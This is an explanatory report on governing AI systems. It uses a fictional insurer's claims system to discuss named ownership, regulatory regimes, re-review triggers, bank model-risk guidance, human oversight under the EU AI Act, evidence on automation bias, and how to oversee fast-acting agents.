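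A named owner's authority also ends at the edge of their organisation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that failures can arise between agents from different organisations, where no single organisation's controls reach. If the insurer's agent and a hospital's agent keep sending each other the same request, either owner can stop their own agent, but the two owners need to know how to contact each other to find the cause.

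### Three ways of assigning ownership

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 for voluntary use, includes a group of recommendations called the govern function. It recommends that organisations document roles and lines of communication, keep an inventory of AI systems and plan how to retire them safely. It also recommends that executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. The framework suits organisations of any size because it lets them choose who owns each system, but this also means a company can follow it by drawing up a chart of committees without naming one person who answers for its claims system.

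US federal agencies must each have a chief AI officer. In April 2025, Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which gave every agency 60 days to appoint one. The officer could be an existing official, such as the CIO. If the officer changes or the post falls vacant, the agency must tell the budget office within 30 days.

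The chief AI officer tracks the agency's high-impact systems, meaning those whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memo presumes that AI used to control health-insurance costs is high-impact. An agency must test such a system, assess its likely effects and have someone who did not help develop the system review the assessment. Only the chief AI officer can waive these requirements. The officer must justify each waiver in writing, report it to the budget office and confirm every year that it is still valid.

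But the chief AI officer does not own each system. Vought tells agencies to let trained officials accept risks at the "lowest appropriate level", preferably the officials responsible for what the system is meant to achieve. For a high-impact system, that official signs the assessment after seeing the reviewer's comments. This arrangement is close to Marsh's position, although the memo sets no penalty for an official who signs carelessly.

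The chief AI officer also has to promote the technology while overseeing its risks. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that a White House fact sheet described the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". An advocate may be reluctant to tell a colleague that a popular system has to stop. The Federation of American Scientists says that agencies with less money, including those whose systems most affect poorer people, may struggle to build the same safeguards.

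The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes senior managers at banks, insurers and other financial firms personally accountable for their part of the business. Each has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map showing how these fit together. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to ensure that their area follows the regulators' rules, and can be fined personally if they don't. The regime assigns responsibility for areas of business rather than individual AI systems, so Marsh might not be a senior manager herself, but someone above her would be.

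What counts as reasonable steps for AI is still unsettled. According to Aveni, which sells AI to financial firms, Sheldon Mills, who led the 2026 review, asked what reasonable steps would look like when a firm relies on a model that updates weekly. His review left the regime unchanged, though the law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expects clarification of how the regime applies to autonomous AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that a committee of MPs had asked for guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance senior managers need about AI.

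An insurer could usefully combine these schemes by requiring a signature for each system, as US agencies do, and a written statement of what its owner answers for, as in the UK. NIST's recommendations would help the insurer build the inventory of systems but would not make anyone answer for them.

### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

The UK regime's best-known technology case involved a bank's IT migration, not AI. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new IT platform, and online, telephone and branch services began to fail almost immediately. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and took at least eight months to resolve fully. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) explains why the regulator fined Carlos Abarca, who had been TSB's CIO.

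According to TSB's records, he was responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS, the IT business of its Spanish parent company, which built and ran the platform. He was also listed in the bank's risk register as the owner of the risk that the migration would cause instability. Before joining TSB he had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company, so the bank had asked him to supervise his former business. The regulator did not list this among his failings, but a company choosing an owner for a vendor's AI system should consider whether the person has similar ties to the vendor.

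SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers. On 5 April it told Abarca in a letter that it expected the platform to be ready, although some tests were unfinished. It had confirmations from three of the four suppliers it considered critical, and the fourth arrived on 10 April. Most of the confirmations listed work still to do. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter or check whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' answers critically. On 17 April he told the board in writing, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The directors received a 972-page memo recommending the migration, but their papers did not include SABIS's letter.

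The Prudential Regulation Authority found that he had relied too heavily on the letter and had failed to make sure that TSB reassessed SABIS after problems with services that had already moved. It fined him £81,620, which was 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, less 30% because he settled early. It did not find that he had been dishonest or had broken the rules deliberately or recklessly. The fine was the first enforcement action against a senior manager under these conduct rules, according to Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank*.

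Having a named owner at TSB helped the regulator after the migration more than it helped customers. Dozens of suppliers and a whole executive committee had contributed to the migration, yet the regulator could identify what one person should have done differently, without holding him responsible for every fault in the platform. But the migration still went wrong, even though TSB had a named owner, a risk department, internal auditors and more than 40 reports from consultants beforehand.

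Marsh could easily make a similar mistake. If the vendor writes that its next update "will be ready" by mid-May, she knows only what the vendor expects. She also needs to see which tests the vendor has finished and how many claims the new version got wrong.

### Scapegoats and defensive managers

The argument for one owner is that someone has to act before a committee can meet, and that shared responsibility lets everyone wait for somebody else. Schellman objects that a single owner can be a single point of failure. In its survey, 37% said the CIO or head of IT was ultimately accountable when AI caused problems, and often the same executive had decided to buy it. Someone who chose a system has a reason to judge it low-risk. Schellman would still keep one accountable executive but have legal, security and other departments contribute to the decision. This seems right, as long as at least one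 of those departments can take a disagreement to the board.

A company could also use the owner as a scapegoat. It might give the title to a middle manager, refuse the budget they ask for and dismiss them after a scandal, or let the blame fall on the case reviewers below them. Senior people don't always escape, however. In an HFS Research survey of 505 executives at large companies, the chief executive owned AI accountability day to day in 6% of organisations but featured in 20% of conversations after an incident, though featuring in a conversation is much less serious than losing a job.

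Fear of blame may make owners defensive. Marsh could reject an update that would help patients, because people will notice a new error sooner than a missed improvement. She could also spend her time collecting signatures. UK financial firms told regulators that the senior managers regime works but parts of it have become an administrative burden, according to Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6*, and the regulators began simplifying it in April 2026. This is the opinion of the regulated firms, and it doesn't show whether the threat of a fine makes managers more careful or only better at paperwork.

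The standard of reasonable steps resolves some of this, because it makes owners accountable for the care they took rather than for every bad outcome. It works only with a fair record of what they could have done. The insurer could therefore record Marsh's requests in its register, with the name of anyone who turns them down. If she asked for two more reviewers in January and the finance director refused, the risk committee should question the finance director as well as Marsh.

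## Approving a system and reviewing it again

On 1 January, Helen Marsh approved one version of the vendor's model for one job in the claims system, using certain data. By 15 April the vendor had replaced the model twice, and the insurer still hadn't finished reviewing the first replacement, though her approval was still on file. An approval is a judgement about a system as it was on a particular day, so the organisation also has to decide what should prompt another review.

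### From inventory to retirement

An inventory is a list of the AI systems an organisation uses or plans to use. The insurer's ownership register can serve as one if staff add each system when they first propose it. A risk tier then determines how much evidence the system needs and how often someone reviews it. The table uses invented details to show how the insurer could take its claims system through each step.

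| Step | Who decides | Evidence | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Marsh, before she signs a contract | What the vendor offers and what the claims department wants it for | Purpose, vendor, data and owner |
| Risk tier | The chief risk officer, after Marsh proposes a tier | What patients could lose if the system is wrong, and whether they could get it back | The tier and the reasons for it |
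| Approval | The board | A trial on 2,000 old claims, and any department's objections | The exact version and use, the signatures, the objections and an expiry date |
| Conditions | The board, when it approves the system | The kinds of claim that the system handled badly in the trial | Limits that somebody can check, such as at most 3% wrong refusals |
| Monitoring | Marsh, every week | Refusals, reviewers' rejections, appeals and internal audit's latest sample | The figures and what Marsh did about them |
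| Re-review | The chief risk officer, or the risk committee if wrong refusals exceed the limit | A comparison of the present version and use with those in the approval | A renewed approval, new conditions or an order to stop |
| Retirement | The risk committee, on Marsh's proposal | A replacement that can handle 40,000 claims a month, and a list of open appeals | The closing date, the last version and the logs behind past refusals |

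Marsh doesn't set the tier herself, because a lower tier would mean less work for her department. In a November 2026 framework for its examiners, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, suggests basing tiers on the possible consequences, how much power to act the system has, and how closely people oversee it (OCC, 2026). Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. On this view, the claims system belongs in the top tier and the tool that sorts the insurer's post belongs near the bottom, though that tool could still delay an urgent letter.

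The insurer should run the trial on its own claims, since a vendor's results may not hold for new patients. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals used to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of admissions. A hospital could have discovered this by testing the model on its past patients before approving it. Old claims are an imperfect test because staff also made mistakes when settling them, so someone should recheck the claims where the system's decision differs from the original one.

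The approval record needs enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the system to tell whether it has changed. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a bank may write down before deployment, including who may use the system, which data it can reach, what actions it could take, and what it is *not* designed to do. The last item is easy to leave out. But if the insurer records that the claims system is not for setting premiums, the pricing team can't later argue that nobody had ruled out that use.

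An approval with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it. If nobody renews the claims system's approval by 31 December, its refusals go back to staff, who can assess them using Marsh's reserve of reviewer hours. Where an organisation can't do without a system, managers will probably extend its approval on the last day. The risk committee should therefore decide on extensions and record its reasons.

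Retiring a system gets less attention than the other steps. Kandikatla and Radeljić's life cycle runs from setting objectives to operation and maintenance, with no separate stage for retirement. A patient whose claim the insurer refused in November might appeal in March, after the system is retired, and Marsh's department would still have to explain the refusal.

### How an approval goes stale

Eva Erpenbach founded an institute that studies how people and AI systems make decisions together. In *Board Oversight of AI*, a July 2026 post on the Oxford law faculty's blog, she argues that a system can keep its approval, documents and place on the risk register while its practical role changes. The insurer's claims system could change in at least four ways without anyone updating the approval record.

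The vendor can update the model, as it did in February, when 310 urgent claims went to the ordinary queue. It can also add a data source that the trial didn't include, such as pharmacy records. The insurer's own IT staff can connect the system to other software. Suppose a clerk sends refusal letters the morning after a reviewer confirms them, which gives the reviewer time to correct a mistake. If IT then connects the claims system to the letter software, the patient gets the refusal within minutes.

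The fourth change, in how people use the system, is the hardest to see. The board approved a system that recommends refusals for reviewers to decide on. If the reviewers get busier and start confirming whatever appears on the screen, the system is making the decisions, although the register still lists them as recommendations. The software hasn't changed, so there is no new version number or vendor's notice to alert Marsh. In a similar example from Erpenbach, staff adopt a tool to summarise documents and later use it to rank or screen them, which can expose the organisation to different legal risks.

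Her remedy is functional continuity review, a periodic check that a system still shapes the same decision, carries the same risk and is subject to the same duty as when it was approved. At the insurer, an ordinary compliance check would establish that a reviewer had confirmed each refusal, while a continuity review would also establish whether the reviewers were still using their own judgment.

Erpenbach gives no figures in her argument on how often approvals go out of date or whether her review would catch it. The review may overlap with the logs companies already keep of every software change, though those logs wouldn't show that reviewers had stopped disagreeing with the system. A more serious problem is that "the same role" is vague enough for a busy manager to tick yes every time. The insurer could make this harder by asking a case reviewer who hasn't seen the approval to describe what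 the system does, then comparing that description with the one in the approval.

### Events that reopen an approval

Erpenbach advises boards to treat material model updates, changes of provider and new connections to other work as events that may reopen an approval. A re-review trigger is such an event, set in advance. It works best when somebody can observe it without having to judge whether the system's role has changed. The insurer's list might be:

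- The vendor announces a new version, or starts using another company's model.
- The system receives a new kind of data.
- IT connects it to other software, or lets it do something it couldn't do before.
- Another department begins to use its output.
- Reviewers reject fewer than 3% of recommended refusals in a month, compared with 5% from January to March.
- Wrong refusals exceed the board's 3% limit, or someone reports a serious incident.
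- The insurer starts selling a type of policy that was not in the trial.
- A change in the law alters what the insurer owes its patients.

Each trigger needs a person who will notice it. The contract can require the vendor to give notice of a new version, and IT can add a question about AI to the form it already uses for software changes. The pricing team probably won't think to tell Marsh that it has started using her system's recommendations, so whoever grants access to the data should tell her.

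When a trigger is met, someone still has to find out why. Reviewers may reject fewer refusals because they have stopped reading them, or because the vendor has improved the model. Internal audit's random sample can help show which. If the share of wrong refusals in the sample has fallen too, the reviewers have less to correct.

### How long a change waits

A fault that appears at a random time and is found only at the next scheduled review goes undetected, on average, for half the interval between reviews. The claims system recommends 4,000 refusals a month, and a full review takes 60 staff hours.

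| Full reviews | Average wait | Refusals recommended during the wait | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 6 months | 24,000 | 60 |
| Once a quarter | About 6 weeks | 6,000 | 240 |
| Before each vendor update goes live | None | None | About 520 |

The last figure is based on an update every six weeks, or 8.7 a year. It is more time than the four case reviewers together work in a month. The overdue February review suggests that the insurer had not set aside that much time.

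Most of the 24,000 refusals would be correct with or without the fault. But if an update made one more recommendation in every hundred wrong, and the reviewers missed all these errors, 240 patients would lose money under annual reviews and 60 under quarterly ones. Annual reviews also miss most versions, because the vendor replaces the model eight or nine times a year and the reviewer examines only the version running in the week of the review.

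Reviewing every update removes the wait only for changes that the vendor makes and announces. It also requires the vendor to keep the old version running until the insurer has finished, and it might not reveal that reviewers had become less careful between updates.

The insurer could save time by giving each update a short check and keeping the full review for changes that seem to matter. If two people each spend three hours per update running old claims through the new version and examining every answer that has changed, the checks take about 52 hours a year. If the checks and other triggers lead to two full reviews, and the insurer also keeps its annual one, the total is about 230 hours, slightly less than quarterly reviews would take. Someone would also look at every update before it reaches patients.

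The short check finds only the faults it looks for. If staff had compared recommended refusals before and after the February update, they could easily have missed the urgent claims going to the wrong queue, because the recommendations might have been correct. The check should include urgent claims and record which queue each one reaches. After any incident, staff should add a similar case to the check.

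Risk tiers save more time than shorter checks. If the insurer's other two systems changed as often as the claims system, full reviews of every update to all three would take about 1,560 hours a year. For the tool that sorts post, a short annual check and the list of triggers are probably enough. The triggers matter more than the tool's low tier suggests, because the tier is a judgement that can become outdated. If the tool began to decide which complaints were worth answering, it would need a higher tier.

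### Fifteen years of model reviews at US banks

Banks have the longest experience with this kind of review. They use statistical models to approve loans, price investments and estimate how much capital they need. In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the OCC issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7. The agencies warned that a model can go wrong because it contains errors, or because people misuse a sound model or misunderstand its limits. The second danger is close to the one Erpenbach describes.

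The guidance relied on independent validation, meaning tests by people who had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in the verdict. Validators had three tasks:

- They examined the model's design and the evidence behind it.
- They monitored its use, and checked that any extension beyond its original scope was valid.
- They compared its output with what later happened.

For the insurer, the third task would mean comparing recommended refusals with the results of appeals and random samples. Banks also had to review each model at least once a year and keep an inventory that included recently retired models. These expectations applied to vendors' models too.

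The Federal Reserve and the OCC also asked for "effective challenge", which means criticism from informed people who can get the model changed. It depends on the critics' incentives, competence and influence. At the insurer, a risk analyst who reports to the chief risk officer would have better incentives than someone on Marsh's staff, but would still need enough influence to delay an update that the claims department wanted.

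Banks have used this system long enough to show that a large organisation can run it, but a measured fall in bad decisions would be stronger evidence that it works. When the agencies revised the guidance in 2026, they cited fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback but gave no figures on how many errors the reviews had caught. The minimum of one review a year also suits a lending model that stays the same for a year much better than a vendor's model that changes every six weeks.

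### What US regulators now expect

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 and applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It drops the annual minimum for reviews. The timing of validation now depends on several factors, including how often and how much the model changes. This could justify more frequent reviews of a vendor's model, but a bank could also use it to justify fewer.

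The amount of work now depends on a model's materiality, which combines its purpose with its importance to the bank's business decisions. A bank may only need to identify and monitor a model with low materiality, and watch for conditions that would make it more material. Banks generally validate a model before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can start early if it applies suitable controls, such as limits on use. An insurer that copied this approach should be careful with materiality, because the agencies define model risk by adverse financial consequences, and a wrong refusal could be disastrous for a patient but barely affect the insurer's finances.

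The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance covers other kinds of AI but excludes AI agents and generative AI, which produces text and other content. The Federal Reserve explains in a footnote that both are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls. A bank could therefore have guidance for a traditional credit-scoring model but not for an agent that handles the same loan applications.

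American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves. The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), said the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

The OCC's November framework, which applies mainly to generative AI and agents, partly fills this gap. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change, and may adapt its validation to models that a vendor continuously updates. But the framework sets no enforceable standards. An examiner could ask whether a bank had reviewed its vendor's latest update, but a bank that hadn't would not be violating the framework.

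Examiners are asking banks more questions about AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a Reuters report from June that regulators had begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. The same month, federal agencies asked for comments on new guidance about third-party risk, which could affect how banks deal with vendors' updates.

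### What UK regulators now expect

The UK has no similar exclusion for generative AI. *SS1/23* (2023), a statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) that took effect in May 2024, covers every type of model that informs a bank's business decisions, "regardless of technology". It therefore appears to cover generative AI that helps a bank decide on loans. It also covers vendors' models and has a principle on independent validation. The PRA expects each bank to make a suitable senior manager responsible for the overall framework.

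The statement applies only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold, so it excludes many smaller banks. For the firms it covers, it seems to carry more weight than its US counterpart. Addleshaw Goddard describes it as having "enforcement bite". According to Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, the PRA also began to apply it in April 2026 to the models these banks use in stress tests.

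In slides for an October 2025 meeting with firms, the Bank of England (2025) asked whether frameworks under SS1/23 were sufficient to deal with the risks of AI. Financial Institutions News reports that in 2023 UK regulators deliberately included factors relevant to AI, and that they intended to build on these in 2026.

If Marsh's insurer were in the UK, SS1/23 would not apply to it, because the statement covers banks, building societies and some investment firms. The insurer would still answer to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat their customers. In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice. The examples help firms apply existing rules to AI, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, reports that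 the regulator found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for technology providers as well as the financial firms that buy from them.

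## The people who check individual AI decisions

At the fictional insurer, four case reviewers confirm or reject each refusal that the claims system recommends. How well they protect patients depends mostly on how long they have for each claim and what happens to them when they disagree with the system.

### Before, during or after a decision

Approval before action means that nothing happens until a person agrees. The insurer handles refusals this way. It can prevent harm, but every case has to wait for a reviewer, including those the system got right.

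Monitoring with the power to intervene means that the system acts alone while a person watches and can stop it. The insurer could pay valid claims this way, with a clerk who halts payments if the daily total suddenly doubles. One clerk can watch far more payments than she could approve, but payments still go out when she isn't watching.

Review after a decision includes appeals and checks of random samples. A reviewer can spend an hour on one case and look for patterns across many, but can only correct harm that is reversible. If an insurer refuses to cover an operation in January and the patient postpones it, the insurer can pay her claim when she wins her appeal in March but can't undo the effects of the delay.

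Researchers often call approval before action "human in the loop" and monitoring "human on the loop".

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the design of high-risk systems, which is mainly the job of the developer (the Act says "provider"). According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the design must enable the people assigned to oversight, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

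- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. If they have reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must suspend it and inform the developer and the regulator. These duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

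If the claims system counted as high-risk, its vendor would have to design it so that people could override its refusals, and the insurer would have to train and support those people. Neither article specifies how many minutes a reviewer needs. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so the insurer could argue that four reviewers are enough. A regulator who disagreed would have to rely on the vague word "necessary".

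The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum. A second person helps most if the two make different mistakes. If each missed half the errors independently, a quarter would get past both. But two people who see the same confident recommendation will probably miss many of the same errors.

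Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for making developers responsible for overseers' awareness of over-reliance, when the design and setting of the work also cause it. They also expect this duty to be difficult to enforce, because it is hard to show that a reviewer agreed with the system out of bias if nobody knows the right answer to the case.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists with tests of whether overseers catch errors. A checklist could show that the insurer's reviewers had attended a course. The insurer would learn more by adding to a quarter's work 100 refusals for invented patients that it knows are wrong. This would take the reviewers 12 hours at their present speed. If they caught 50, their true success rate would probably be between 40% and 60%. The insurer should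 tell them that it runs such tests, but not which cases are invented.

### Seven minutes for each refusal

The reviewers have 480 hours a month for 4,000 refusals, or 7.2 minutes per refusal. Suppose a proper reading takes 20 minutes, with 15 to assess the claim from scratch and five to work out why the system reached a different answer. The insurer would then need 1,333 hours a month. Each reviewer spends 120 hours a month on refusals, so the insurer would need 12 reviewers instead of four.

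People could assess the same 4,000 claims in 1,000 hours without a recommendation from the system. The insurer still saves time overall because the system handles the other 36,000 claims. But all the time saved on refusals comes from reviewers not reading them properly.

If 5% of the recommended refusals are wrong, reviewers receive 200 wrong ones a month. If they catch half, they still confirm the other 100. That is 2.6% of the 3,900 refusals they confirm, just within the board's 3% limit.

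The insurer did worse than this from January to March. Reviewers rejected 600 recommendations and missed an estimated 990 wrong refusals. Even if every rejection was right, they caught only 38% of the errors. To meet the board's limit with that many errors, they would have to catch about 80%. It may be easier to improve the system's recommendations than to get reviewers to catch that many errors with seven minutes per claim.

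Reviewers need training and information as well as time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that their training include cases where the system is known to be wrong. It also recommends showing them the system's confidence level, the factors behind its answer and its limits when they make a decision. The insurer's reviewers also need the hospital's original letter, because a summary written by the system may omit the fact it overlooked.

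They also need the authority to reject a recommendation without being penalized for it. The penalty can be informal. If the insurer ranks reviewers by claims closed per hour, and a rejection takes ten minutes to write up while a confirmation takes one click, the most careful reviewer will rank as the slowest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns about this effect of speed targets on people's careers.

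### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, as when a reviewer confirms a bad refusal. It can also lead them to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as when staff assumed that the urgent queue was complete although 310 claims had gone elsewhere.

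Expertise reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Wrong suggestions were unusually common, at 12 of the last 40, so the figures don't show how often such errors happen in hospitals.

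Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions tables. Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like typing slips, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the rules for a valid figure. Many wrong refusals at the insurer would also take an understanding of the rules to catch, such as a refusal based on a policy exclusion that doesn't apply to the patient.

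Beck and colleagues also made some participants type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. These participants let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). A small bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it. The insurer could at least make confirming a refusal take as much effort as overturning one, since a missed error harms a patient more than an unnecessary second look does.

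People can also adopt an AI system's biases. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for 16 jobs from equally qualified men of different races. Participants who had no AI, or a neutral one, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates, while those with a biased AI made biased choices, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). The EU Policy Lab (2025) found a similar problem among human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who were just as likely to follow an AI that was not designed to be fair as one that was.

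These experiments may overstate the problem in ordinary work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, who earn more by finishing quickly. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker when specialists did tasks like those in their own jobs. The insurer's reviewers are specialists, but like the online workers, they have a strong reason to finish quickly.

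### When checking helped

Denmark's largest job portal, Jobindex, gives its recruiters an AI's list of candidates for each job. They can use or ignore the list, and can also search the CV database themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months, comparing women's chance of selection with men's as a ratio, where 1 would mean equal chances.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
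|---|---|
| The AI alone (its top candidates) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters, from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters, searching without the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters, using the list and then searching | 0.85 |

Recruiters chose when to use the list, so the jobs in the last two rows may differ. But this explains little of the improvement over the AI's own choices, because the list's top candidates alone would have scored 0.71 for the jobs where recruiters used it. Kaya works for Jobindex, and the study measured gender balance rather than whether recruiters found better candidates.

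The recruiters had advantages that the insurer's reviewers lack. They looked at about 106 CVs per job and could find alternatives instead of only accepting or rejecting a suggestion. The candidates who got closer attention were also a more balanced group. The CV database hid names, photographs and gender, which may have helped too.

Warnings can also help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half the doctors, chosen at random, also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors' (95% confidence interval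 1.4 to 13.9).

This trial was small, and it doesn't show which of the two warnings helped. The insurer could use a second model to flag doubtful refusals, but both models might make the same mistake. A hurried reviewer could then be even more likely to confirm a wrong refusal because the second model hadn't flagged it.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argued that a human check can do harm even when the reviewers try their best. Of the 41 policies he examined from around the world, 20 restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised officials' discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input without defining it. He concluded from the research of the time that people couldn't reliably do what these policies expected of them. He argued that the policies could therefore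 legitimise flawed systems, because the promise of a human check reassured people who might otherwise have rejected those systems.

In one of Green's examples, a 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a computer's risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because he would have received the same one without the score. Green saw a contradiction in this, because a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it then has to be good enough to justify those changes. He argued that if officials trust a system only because people will often overrule it, they should improve it or stop using it.

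Green proposed that agencies justify each system in writing, with evidence that any human check works, and get public approval before using the system. The EU Policy Lab's results support his doubts about reviewers. But the cases of the Danish recruiters and the doctors with traffic lights suggest that people can correct an AI when the work is well designed.

Later work also complicates his claim that explanations don't help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* examined how the format of an AI's explanation affects doctors. Across 2,020 assessments by 101 radiologists, step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice (*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*).

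Green allowed for such findings when he called the limits of better oversight an open question. His general pessimism about reviewers now looks too strong, but his demand for evidence still holds up. The insurer's directors should ask whether they would have approved the claims system without the reviewers, because if not, they relied on a safeguard that nobody had tested.

### The moral crumple zone

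When an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the human protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Green describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said facial recognition had not failed. The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it.

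The detective was still partly to blame, because he could have investigated properly before making an arrest. Elish's idea is more useful as a warning to look at who set the conditions than as a defence for everyone who operates a machine.

Suppose one of the insurer's reviewers takes six minutes to confirm a refusal of cancer treatment, and the refusal turns out to be wrong. The log records her name and the time, but not who decided that four reviewers were enough. The insurer could give the same claim to the other three reviewers, mixed in with their ordinary work and with the same information. If they also confirm the refusal, the working conditions are probably at fault, and Marsh is accountable for those as the system's owner. If all three overturn the refusal within six minutes, it is fair to ask the first reviewer what went wrong.

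### When agents act faster than people can read

AI agents can create more work than reviewers can handle. Suppose the insurer's agent for collecting missing hospital documents completes 20,000 ten-step tasks a month. At half a minute per step, approving every step would take 1,667 hours a month and require 14 reviewers. They could still miss a harmful combination of steps that each looked harmless.

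Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the risks of multi-agent systems. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a cyberattack in which the intruder moved between computers in 27 seconds, too fast for someone to read an alert, judge it and cut off access. They propose software that permits, modifies or blocks each action and sends only ambiguous ones to a person. Nobody has yet tested their design in practice.

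Under proposals of this kind, people set limits on what an agent may do, check a sample of its finished work and handle the exceptions, instead of approving every step. The insurer might let its agent write only to the hospital named in a claim, request only documents on an approved list and send at most three emails per claim. If 2% of tasks fell outside these limits, reviewers would have 400 exceptions a month, which would take 133 hours at 20 minutes each.

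The reviewers could also check 300 finished tasks chosen at random, which would take another 100 hours at the same pace. If they found no faults, the insurer could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of tasks were faulty. But 1% of the 20,000 monthly tasks is 200, so a clean sample can't rule out rare errors, including very serious ones. Two reviewers could do all this work, but they would see only a small part of what the agent did.

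Software flags only the exceptions its designers thought to look for, so it won't flag a confident mistake that an agent makes within its limits. The longer-term monitoring that Gaube and colleagues recommend might reveal such mistakes, but too late to prevent irreversible actions. Before an agent sends a patient's medical records to a new address, a person should approve it, even if the hospital has to wait until morning.

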